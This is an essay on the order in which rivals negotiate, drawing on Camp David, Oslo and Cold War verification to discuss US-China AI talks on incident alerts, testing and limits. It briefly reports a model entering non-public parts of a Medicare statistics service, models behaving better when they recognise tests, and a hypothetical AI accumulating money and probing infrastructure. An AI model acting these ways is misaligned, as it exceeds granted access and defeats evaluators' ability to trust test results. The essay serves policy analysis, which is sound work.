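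Packages have their own problem, which is that one bad part can sink the rest. The UN conference that wrote the modern law of the sea ran as a package from 1973 to 1982. Coastal states got wide economic zones and naval powers kept their passage through straits, but the United States objected to the rules on mining the deep seabed and refused to sign the whole convention. (It follows most of the rest anyway.)

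Colombia's government and the FARC rebels mixed the two methods. They negotiated land reform first and left justice for war crimes until later, but agreed that no chapter would be binding until all were done. They made an exception for landmines, which they began clearing together in 2015, more than a year before the final agreement.

### Who concedes first

Whoever concedes first may get nothing back. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and addressed Israel's parliament without securing anything in return. Over the following months Begin offered far less than Sadat wanted, and several Arab governments broke with Egypt. But the visit convinced many Israelis that Egypt meant to make peace, which probably made it easier for Begin to give up the Sinai Peninsula later.

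Negotiators can reduce the risk by splitting a concession into instalments, so that neither side has to give everything before it has received something. Under the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in 1979, Israel had nine months to leave roughly two thirds of the Sinai. The two countries would exchange ambassadors a month after that, and Israel would leave the rest within three years of ratification.

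A side can also leave a concession with the mediator, to be used only if the other side makes one too. In August 1993 Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, told the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, that Israel might leave the Golan Heights if Syria met a list of conditions. Christopher took the idea to Syria's president. Rabin complained that he had meant Christopher to hold it in reserve, and the Syrians treated it as a commitment for years afterwards. A side that leaves a concession with a mediator should say exactly when the mediator may use it.

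### Camp David and the single text

Sadat opened at Camp David with a paper that demanded Israel's withdrawal from all the land it had taken in 1967 and compensation for war damage. He also privately gave Carter a list of concessions he was prepared to make. Begin was furious about the paper. After three bitter meetings in the first days, Carter stopped bringing the two men together to negotiate.

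The Americans turned instead to the single text, a method that the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher had been recommending. They listened to each delegation and wrote a complete draft. On 10 September they took it to the Israelis and asked what was wrong with it, rather than whether they would accept it. They revised it and took the new version to the Egyptians the next day. They kept consulting and revising in this way, and Carter asked for a yes or no only when they thought they could not improve the text further. Fisher counted about 23 drafts in 13 days.

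The method works because criticising a draft is much less risky for a government than making an offer. Neither side has to write down what it would give up or defend the text as its own. The mediator also learns which objections are serious, because the sides repeat them in every round. With a mediator's proposal, the sides usually see the terms only once, when they have to accept or reject them. The two methods work well together because the last draft of a single text makes a good mediator's proposal.

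The order in which the sides see a draft can matter. At Camp David, the Egyptians received a text that the Israelis had already revised. Egypt's foreign minister, Muhammad Ibrahim Kamel, thought his president was conceding far too much and resigned before the signing.

The most important choice was to split the text in two. Carter wrote the Sinai draft on 12 September, and Sadat accepted it with few changes. The next day Carter spent about 11 hours on the broader draft, which covered the West Bank and Gaza. He worked through it with one trusted lawyer from each side, Aharon Barak for Israel and Osama el-Baz for Egypt. Sadat and Begin signed the two frameworks on 17 September, and these treated the issues very differently.

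| Issue | What the leaders did in September 1978 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sinai | Israel would return all of it in exchange for peace | Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982 |
| Israeli settlements in Sinai | Begin left the decision to parliament | Parliament voted 84 to 19 to give them up |
| West Bank and Gaza | Self-government for five years, with talks on their final status to start by the third year | Talks on self-government lapsed in 1982 |
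| New settlements in the West Bank | Carter understood that Begin had promised a freeze for as long as the talks lasted | Begin said he had promised three months |
| Jerusalem | Each side stated its position in a separate letter | Still unsettled |

The frameworks did not make peace over Sinai conditional on progress in the West Bank. Once Egypt had its land and Israel had peace with its strongest neighbour, Israel had little reason to hurry over the rest, as in the numerical example above. Camp David was still worthwhile, since Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in 25 years and have not fought one since. Carter also promised American money and new air bases in Israel to replace those in Sinai, and no mediator between the United States and China would have comparable resources to offer.

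### The five-year interim period

The Declaration of Principles, which Israel and the PLO signed in September 1993, reused the Camp David timetable. Palestinians would govern themselves for an interim period of up to five years. Talks on Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, borders and security would start by the beginning of the third year.

The case for postponing these issues was strong. Nobody in 1993 could have written a text on Jerusalem that both Rabin and Arafat could sign. In the meantime, Palestinians would gain a government and Israelis would see whether it could prevent attacks. After a few years, the hard questions might look easier.

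But the Declaration did not say where the interim period was leading or mention a Palestinian state, so each side had a reason to spend the five years improving its position for the final talks. Israel could do this more easily because it controlled most of the land. The number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Opponents also had time to act. In February 1994 an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians in a mosque in Hebron. Hamas began a campaign of suicide bombings in Israel that April, and an Israeli extremist killed Rabin in November 1995.

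The final-status talks opened on time in May 1996, but weeks later an election brought in an Israeli government hostile to the whole arrangement. The talks did not properly resume until 1999, when the five years ran out. Neither side faced any agreed penalty for missing the deadlines.

Taking the hard issues first, as a package, might not have worked in 1993 either. When the two sides did tackle them all together, at a second Camp David summit in July 2000, they failed, and an uprising began two months later. But the interim period does show that a delay helps whichever side can change the situation in the meantime, and this matters for AI.

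### The regional arms talks of 1992–95

The same peace process produced the less famous Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) talks, chaired by the United States and Russia. Israel met with about a dozen Arab states, including Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and a Palestinian delegation. Syria and Lebanon stayed away, and Iran and Iraq were not invited.

The talks went surprisingly well for three years. The delegations drafted rules on giving notice of large military exercises and on avoiding clashes at sea. They set up a message network with a temporary hub in The Hague and planned a regional security centre in Amman. Several of the Arab governments had never before held official military discussions with Israel.

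Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though almost everyone believes it does. It wanted to start with confidence-building measures, limited steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side, and would discuss a zone free of nuclear weapons only after the whole region was at peace. Egypt wanted Israel's nuclear status on the agenda from early on, because its officials feared that Israel would get the benefits of normal relations with its neighbours and keep its weapons for ever.

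The dispute reached a crisis as countries prepared to decide, in April and May 1995, whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Egypt did not want to do so while Israel, which had never joined, remained outside the treaty. Egypt would not let the practical measures go further without progress on the nuclear question, and Israel would not change its position. The last full meeting took place in Tunis in December 1994, and the talks had collapsed by the end of 1995.

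Egypt could wreck the process because every measure needed its support. It also had little to lose, since it was already at peace with Israel and could telephone the Israeli army. In terms of the earlier example, the warning system was worth very little to Egypt, so even a small chance of getting the package was reason enough to hold out.

### Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have had a similar argument over AI for almost three years. According to a Fudan University account, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They reached very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, which reproduced the Chinese summary.

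The two sides sent delegations that could not discuss the same issues. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes an American team with technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, and a Chinese team of foreign policy specialists who wanted looser export controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led for China, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical negotiations on AI. A mediator who had asked both governments for their delegation lists a month earlier would have seen this mismatch.

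Some progress followed the Geneva talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the delegations did not meet again.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold one (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). But nobody signed anything, and by September the advanced chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

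The substantive talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were excluded. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these controls as what Beijing "has most consistently wanted reopened". China's summary of the talks listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

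Xi reached Washington later that week, and Beijing accepted both a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The governments did not fully agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and wrote that both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, promptly set a limit on the talks, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the visit, China's Foreign Ministry took nearly the opposite position. Its spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it (Wu and Feng, 2026, Chinese-language Xinhua report).

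Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. China's Commerce Ministry called the Manhattan talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments then promised another exchange by November, but they had not announced a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen two days later, but reports of the summit describe no separate AI session, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December.

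The incident channel is just as vague. The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

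In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

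### Chips and the nuclear question

This dispute closely resembles the one in ACRS. The United States has an advantage in chips, as Israel had in nuclear weapons, and wants confidence-building measures now but will not negotiate over that advantage. China, like Egypt, objects to the advantage and could refuse to discuss anything else until it is on the agenda. The Geneva meeting failed partly because of this disagreement.

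But China has not refused. It accepted the incident channel after Greer had ruled out any discussion of chips, and Xi went ahead with the agreement on military decisions days after Washington tightened the controls. The simplest explanation is that a warning about a runaway American model, which Beijing cannot stop alone, matters far more to it than notice of an exercise did to Cairo. Beijing would lose that warning by refusing, so holding out for chips makes less sense.

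China can also raise chips in the trade talks, which run alongside the AI talks and involve the same senior officials, so it can press the issue without stopping the discussion of incidents. But this arrangement might also weaken the incident channel, since a government that is angry about trade can easily punish the other side by cancelling a meeting on AI. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan.

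Singer thinks Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. One good reason to do so is that the United States would in effect concede first, even if both sides signed at the same time, because it could not recall chips after delivery, while China could break a promise to test models carefully the next day. Rented computing power would be easier to exchange in stages. Washington could allow Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount abroad for six months and renew the permission if Beijing had kept its side of the deal. The Commerce Department's November restrictions closed off much of this option.

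The concession may also be worth less to Beijing than Washington assumes. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips, the most advanced they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, but if its companies do not want the H200, offering them more would gain Washington little.

### Warnings first

The two governments have chosen to start with incident warnings, the easiest of the available options because neither has to slow down. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in its title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

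The parties need to define an incident before they set up a telephone line for reporting one. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare gives two useful examples. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country has begun to accumulate money and probe critical infrastructure. Both are easy cases because anyone would want the call to be made.

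A real incident from 2026 is a harder case. During an internal exercise in June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American official might well have decided that a harmless look at statistics was not a national security event, while a Chinese official who found the intrusion without any warning might have decided that it was.

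A mediator could deal with this by applying the single text to examples. The mediator would write 20 invented incidents and ask each delegation separately which ones it would want to hear about and which ones it would be willing to report. The delegations would then negotiate over the gap between the two lists. Experts have already begun work on the vocabulary. According to CISS, more than 40 members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue worked on terms related to "loss of control" and on how to grade risks in Munich in February 2026.

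The channel also needs people who understand the alert. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience in the existing lines between the two governments, which include a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. Governments can only report what companies tell them, so during the Hugging Face breach, a channel between the governments would have carried nothing for days unless a law or contract had required companies to report quickly.

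Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials often treat contact as something a country earns through good behaviour, while Americans treat it as a safeguard for times when countries behave badly. A government could also abuse the channel by passing off its own deliberate cyberattack as an accident, and one such lie would make later alerts hard to believe.

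### Testing first

Singer would start with how to test models for extreme dangers. He argues that this conversation was impossible in 2024 but is possible now because China takes the risks more seriously. For instance, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that its results were similar to his company's. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams without sharing specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that draw out sensitive information.

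Bessent already expects talks about testing. They will need engineers on both delegations, which the Geneva talks lacked, and help from the companies, which know the most about their own models. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

A large advantage of starting with testing rather than warnings is that it prepares both sides to agree on limits. They cannot agree to restrict models with a dangerous ability until they can measure that ability in the same way. Geophysicists provided such a measure for nuclear tests when they worked out how to detect explosions by seismic monitoring.

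Talks on testing AI models could go on for years without affecting any model, with each side sharing only what it has already published. Worse, one side could learn from the other's choice of tests what the other's best models can do. Some models also now recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result, so both governments could agree on a test and be falsely reassured by the results.

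### Limits first

The third possible order starts with the hard issue, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on letting AI improve itself without human review. This order would do the most good if it worked, because a warning system only helps after something has gone wrong.

It needs much more than the other two. Both governments would have to control their companies, have a way to check on each other, and agree on who stops first. The leading side would give up the most at the beginning because it has the most to hold back. Trump said when he agreed to the alert system in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Xi has spoken more warmly about human control, but China has not offered a limit on its own models, and the side that is behind gives up little by calling for restraint.

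The agreement on military decisions is the closest thing to a limit so far. It covers a case where the two governments' interests already match, since neither general staff wants a machine to start a war. It has no means of verification, and it doesn't define "involved", so a tired officer who approves a machine's recommendation in four seconds could count as involved.

Making limits a precondition for everything else would repeat Egypt's mistake. If campaigners had persuaded either government to refuse an incident channel until the other accepted a cap on training, the two governments would now have neither.

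### Are small steps too slow?

Many people who worry about AI would answer that this patience suits territorial disputes but makes no sense for AI. The two governments took 34 months to get from agreeing to talk, in San Francisco, to agreeing on a channel, without defining what counts as an incident. At the UN panel's estimated rate, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubled about five to eight times in those months. A five-year interim period like the one in 1993 would allow at least eight more doublings.

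The objection is right that delay favours whoever can change the facts in the interim, and companies are changing them every month. But that is not a reason to start with limits, which neither government would accept today. It would be better to work on several issues at once. The incident channel should start now, without waiting for progress on other issues, as mine clearance did in Colombia. A technical group could compare tests at the same time. A third team could work on limits, with a mediator drafting a single text that commits nobody until leaders decide they want it.

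Governments usually want an agreement most in the days after a disaster, when they have the least time to write one. Limits drafted before anyone was ready to sign, and already criticised a dozen times by engineers from both countries, would be very useful then.

Deciding what should bring such a text into force is harder. Dates did not work in 1996 or 1999. An event might work better. The two governments could agree, for example, that limits on training will take effect once a model on either side can break into a well-defended network unaided in most attempts. Neither side would then have to give up its lead before the danger was plain to both. But the event depends on a test, and a company that does not want the limits has a reason not to run it. The models of late 2026 have also probably passed any threshold that negotiators would have found alarming when they met in Geneva. Negotiators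 would therefore have to set the trigger ahead of the best current models and leave it there, though both governments would be tempted to move it as their own companies got close.

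## Building trust through people and joint technical work

A trigger for limits would work only if each government believed that the other would run the test honestly and act on the result. Negotiators call this trust, but they use the word for several things, and one can exist without the others. An envoy may like his counterpart and know from experience that he keeps his word. He may believe that the counterpart's government wants the agreement. Or he may be able to check what that government does.

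In 1982, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky got on well enough to work through a missile deal together in the woods. Sixteen months later, Kvitsinsky brought Nitze a message that Moscow used to embarrass Nitze in front of America's allies. Kvitsinsky may well have been sincere in 1982, but his government later gave him different orders.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, distinguishes personal trust from "working trust", which he defines as "a pragmatic trust in the other's interest in achieving and maintaining peace". A government can have working trust without liking the other side, as long as it thinks the other side would lose by breaking the agreement. Kelman thinks that without working trust, a settlement depends on surveillance.

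### How much trust is enough

Suppose two governments each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. A side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it alone races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing alone scores less than joint restraint because a reckless race endangers even the winner.

If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of holding back is 4*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds, and few officials in Washington or Beijing would put it that high.

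Suppose that checks would reveal a secret race early enough for the side that held back to recover some of the lost ground. Holding back alone then yields 1.5 instead of 0, and *p* needs to be only one third. A government could do better by holding back even if it thinks the other side will probably cheat. If the checks catch cheating only half the time, holding back alone yields 0.75 on average, and the threshold rises to five ninths, or about 56 per cent.

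Bessent's remarks about the American lead suggest a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing alone might have a payoff of 5. Limiting the loser's losses would then not be enough. The checks would also have to reduce what the cheater gains, for example by letting the other side start racing again within weeks.

Checks cost money and reveal secrets, so governments will accept only a limited number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which the United States and China can sustain restraint only as long as each country's gain from cooperation covers the price of enough monitoring to discourage cheating. In the worked example, they can sustain it for almost 19 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents them from starting. The exact figures depend on guesses about how much each country values winning, but they are a good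 reason to work on cheaper monitoring before anyone needs it.

### Kelman's workshops

From the early 1970s Kelman ran problem-solving workshops, small private meetings meant to show each side what the other needs and fears. He developed the method from the work of John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, and used it mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. Kelman and Cohen's *The Problem-Solving Workshop* describes unofficial, direct talks between members of the two groups, guided by social scientists.

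A typical workshop brought together three to six people from each side for a long weekend. Kelman looked for people with political influence but no power to commit anyone, such as members of parliament, former officers, journalists, and academics who advised leaders. Nobody tallied concessions, and participants did not have to reach an agreement.

The organisers first met each group alone. When the groups came together, each explained its basic needs and fears, and the other had to show that it had understood them. The participants looked for solutions only after this step, and the solutions had to meet both groups' needs. They then discussed what would stop their own leaders from accepting those solutions. Finally, they asked what each side could say or do to make acceptance easier for the other.

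This order would suit advisers to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese participant might say that Beijing fears an American AI system powerful enough to make China's nuclear deterrent useless. The Americans would have to describe that fear accurately before arguing that it is exaggerated. They might also learn whether Beijing fears losing control of its own AI, which would be a better guide to its likely behaviour than any promise.

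The evidence for the workshops is thin. Rouhana, who ran some of them with Kelman, wrote in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that organisers usually leave their goals vague and tend to overestimate their own effect. To show that the method works, they would have to connect what happens in the room to a change in the participants, and that change to events in the conflict. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, gave the practitioners' view in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues), arguing that cause and effect are hard to demonstrate in this kind of work. That is true, but it does not answer Rouhana's criticism. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) counted 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and found that organisers' beliefs about how ideas reach officials had not been validated.

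Kelman saw how fragile the results were. He thought that a working partnership had begun to form between Israeli and Palestinian leaders soon after the Oslo agreement. But the new attitudes exist alongside the old, distrustful ones, which can return "in their full force" when circumstances change. He believed that a lasting peace between peoples who deny each other's right to a homeland also requires each to revise its identity. The two AI rivals do not need so deep a change, because neither country's identity depends on denying that the other should exist.

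Talking may also be less effective than working together. Harmat (2026), in *Climatic Justice program Evaluation Report*, evaluated a dialogue programme that ran during an acute conflict and found that shared tasks did most to connect the groups, which had struggled to connect through talk alone. This was one programme, and its participants were not bargaining over weapons, but Cold War scientists had a similar experience.

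### Osgood's announced concessions

In 1962 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that one superpower could build trust without any meeting by starting a series of small concessions on its own. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

A government first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces each step in advance, carries it out on schedule even if the other side has agreed to nothing, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. The steps should be easy to check and should never weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next steps get bigger. If the other side takes advantage, the government answers that particular act and then returns to the series. A single concession can look like weakness or a trick, but a long series of steps carried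 out as announced is harder to dismiss.

President Kennedy came close to this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet press printed his speech in full. The two governments agreed on a hotline within two weeks, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. But Moscow had agreed to talks on a test ban before the speech, so Kennedy's announcement does not fully explain these results.

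The method has also failed with nuclear testing. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped testing, and President Eisenhower followed within months, but the Soviets resumed in 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda, said that nobody could verify it, and never joined. The Soviets resumed testing after 19 months.

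For AI, a government could announce that it will publish a safety test, then invite foreign scientists to watch the test in use, and then give notice of a large training run. Each step would require little sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a government hoping to dominate its rivals with AI would gladly make small concessions to look harmless until it was ready. Such concessions therefore do little to distinguish it from a peaceful government. Osgood's critics raised the same problem about the Cold War, and it is worse with AI.

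### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The dispute over Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing led to the best example of trust built through joint technical work. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviets could explode a bomb in a huge cavern and reduce its seismic signal by a factor of 300. The Soviets feared a large quota of inspections on their territory.

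Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to put seismometers near the test sites. Cochran (2026) recalls in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts* that he first thought of monitoring only Nevada, but realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour Moscow. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists monitor both sites. A young Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing, which ended the plan.

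Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, had a similar idea. At a conference in Copenhagen the previous October, he had proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). American and Soviet scientists already knew one another from academy exchanges and the Pugwash conferences, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, helped Velikhov organise a workshop in Moscow for May 1986. Before the trip, Cochran and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed State Department officials, including Nitze. The deputy secretary sent them a short letter that neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go.

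Cochran presented his plan on 22 May. Velikhov sent the Americans on a couple of days' holiday while he sought approval, and on 28 May Velikhov and DeWind signed the agreement. It provided for American and Soviet seismologists to jointly run three stations around each country's main test site. In a talk the following year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran said that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the time of the signing. In 2026 Cochran remembered him as a risk-taker who had gone ahead before getting the permissions he needed.

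Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for the instruments in just over a week. The team reached Moscow at the start of July with 20 tons of equipment, but Velikhov was in hospital and they had no permission to travel to the test area. Cochran then negotiated a memorandum with another member of the Soviet Academy, which stated that recording weapons tests "is not necessary to the success of the joint research". This addressed the Soviet military's main worry, and the scientists lost nothing by it while the halt in testing lasted. On 9 July they set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk.

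The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the project the same day. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) instructed the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the agreement. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report featuring American scientists at one of the stations.

So Reagan's officials were right that Moscow wanted publicity. But a government that planned secret tests would hardly have let foreigners run seismometers about 200 kilometres from its test site. By the end of August three stations were working. The Soviets then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep for better instruments, which NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) expected to detect explosions of only a few tons. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons.)

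### What the stations changed

On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, the first time it had passed a binding halt. According to the NRDC, several moderate members saw the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. But House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Congress did not force a stop to American testing until 1992. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests followed in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

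The Soviet Union was much quicker than the United States to admit the other side's scientists. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose station sites in Nevada. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method for measuring the yield of large explosions. Moscow refused because it saw the demand as a way to reopen a treaty that both countries had already signed. The seismologists eventually spent seven days in the United States and, while in California, picked the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Soviet team did not reach Nevada until 1988. Cochran complained in 1987 that his American team could travel and work more freely in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues could in the United States.

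When the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each Kazakh station before every test and sealed the instruments. Restarting them was slow, and at first the stations were off about half the time. The shutdowns did limited damage because the project was meant to detect secret tests, and the NRDC now received formal notice of the announced ones.

In the first week of September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, explains that they wanted to measure how sensitive the stations were, how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock, and how chemical blasts differed from nuclear ones and from earthquakes. The explosions served as calibration, because scientists need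 recordings from known sources before they can interpret other signals.

Calibration also helped to settle Washington's accusation that Moscow was breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Seismic waves lose less energy beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from far away than an American one of the same size. Scientists could correct the estimates for Soviet tests by using instruments in Kazakhstan to record American tests of known yield, because a wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would in the opposite direction. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

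In 1988 the two governments measured each other's tests in an official joint experiment, and two years later they ratified the treaty containing the 150-kiloton limit. The private project probably helped, but nearly all accounts of it come from people who took part. Gorbachev's wish for arms control mattered more. The stations removed one of Reagan's arguments against a test ban, but he opposed a ban as much as before.

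The NRDC described itself as an "honest broker", but it openly wanted a test ban, and in Kydd's model nobody should believe a mediator with such a preference. The NRDC avoided this problem by offering data from instruments that both sides ran, so neither government had to take its word. Campaigners who want to slow AI, and whose warnings both governments discount, could do the same.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

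Velikhov and Cochran planned their next project on a flight back from Nevada. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, arguing that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without an intrusive inspection. Velikhov had heard from someone in the Soviet Academy who claimed to have an instrument that could detect a warhead from a mile away. A joint study group calculated that this was impossible, and Cochran suggested demonstrating this on a real ship. Before spending $100,000 on equipment, he asked Velikhov whether the ship was certain, and rightly trusted him when he said yes.

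On 5 July 1989 the scientists had access to the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for one day, with a nuclear-armed missile in one of its launchers. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter registered the warhead from as far as 70 metres away. American and Soviet physicists measured the warhead's gamma rays from on board, and three members of Congress watched.

The result disappointed anyone who had hoped to monitor fleets from a distance, because the helicopter could detect nuclear warheads on a ship but not necessarily count them. The experiment was still useful, because a treaty that relied on the mile-long claim would have failed. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had also flown the system over American ships, so a detector built for verification could also be used for spying.

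### The laboratories and the Cox report

American and Chinese weapons scientists tried something similar in the 1990s. From about 1994, staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, met counterparts from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They discussed how to verify a test ban and how to prevent the theft of nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting such material in Beijing.

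In its May 1999 report, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on American warheads and treated contact between American and Chinese laboratories as part of the danger. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secret data but never with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail and pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Scholars at Stanford found several of the Cox report's claims unsupported, but this did not save the exchanges, which stopped in 1999. Beijing also had little wish to continue them after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, by mistake according to Washington. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material returned slowly in the 2000s, and a joint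 training centre opened in Beijing in 2016.

The Kazakh project also had powerful enemies in Washington, but its American staff were academic seismologists who did not know how to build a bomb, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of sharing that knowledge. The laboratories, by contrast, sent people who had it. The comparison is imperfect, since Gorbachev was opening his country in 1986, while relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse in 1999. Still, it suggests that the first joint projects on AI should use university engineers rather than staff who train the most advanced models. The organisers should also keep a complete record of what each side showed the other, so that they can answer accusations.

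### What rivals could safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research for four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

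| Area | What rivals could work on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, or that an audit is accurate | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself, or someone builds in a back door that fakes compliance |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
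| Infrastructure | Shared testing software, or a joint research cluster | A partner uses the chips for something else or tampers with the system |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers, or research on what a test score really shows | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance also help a rival to improve its own |

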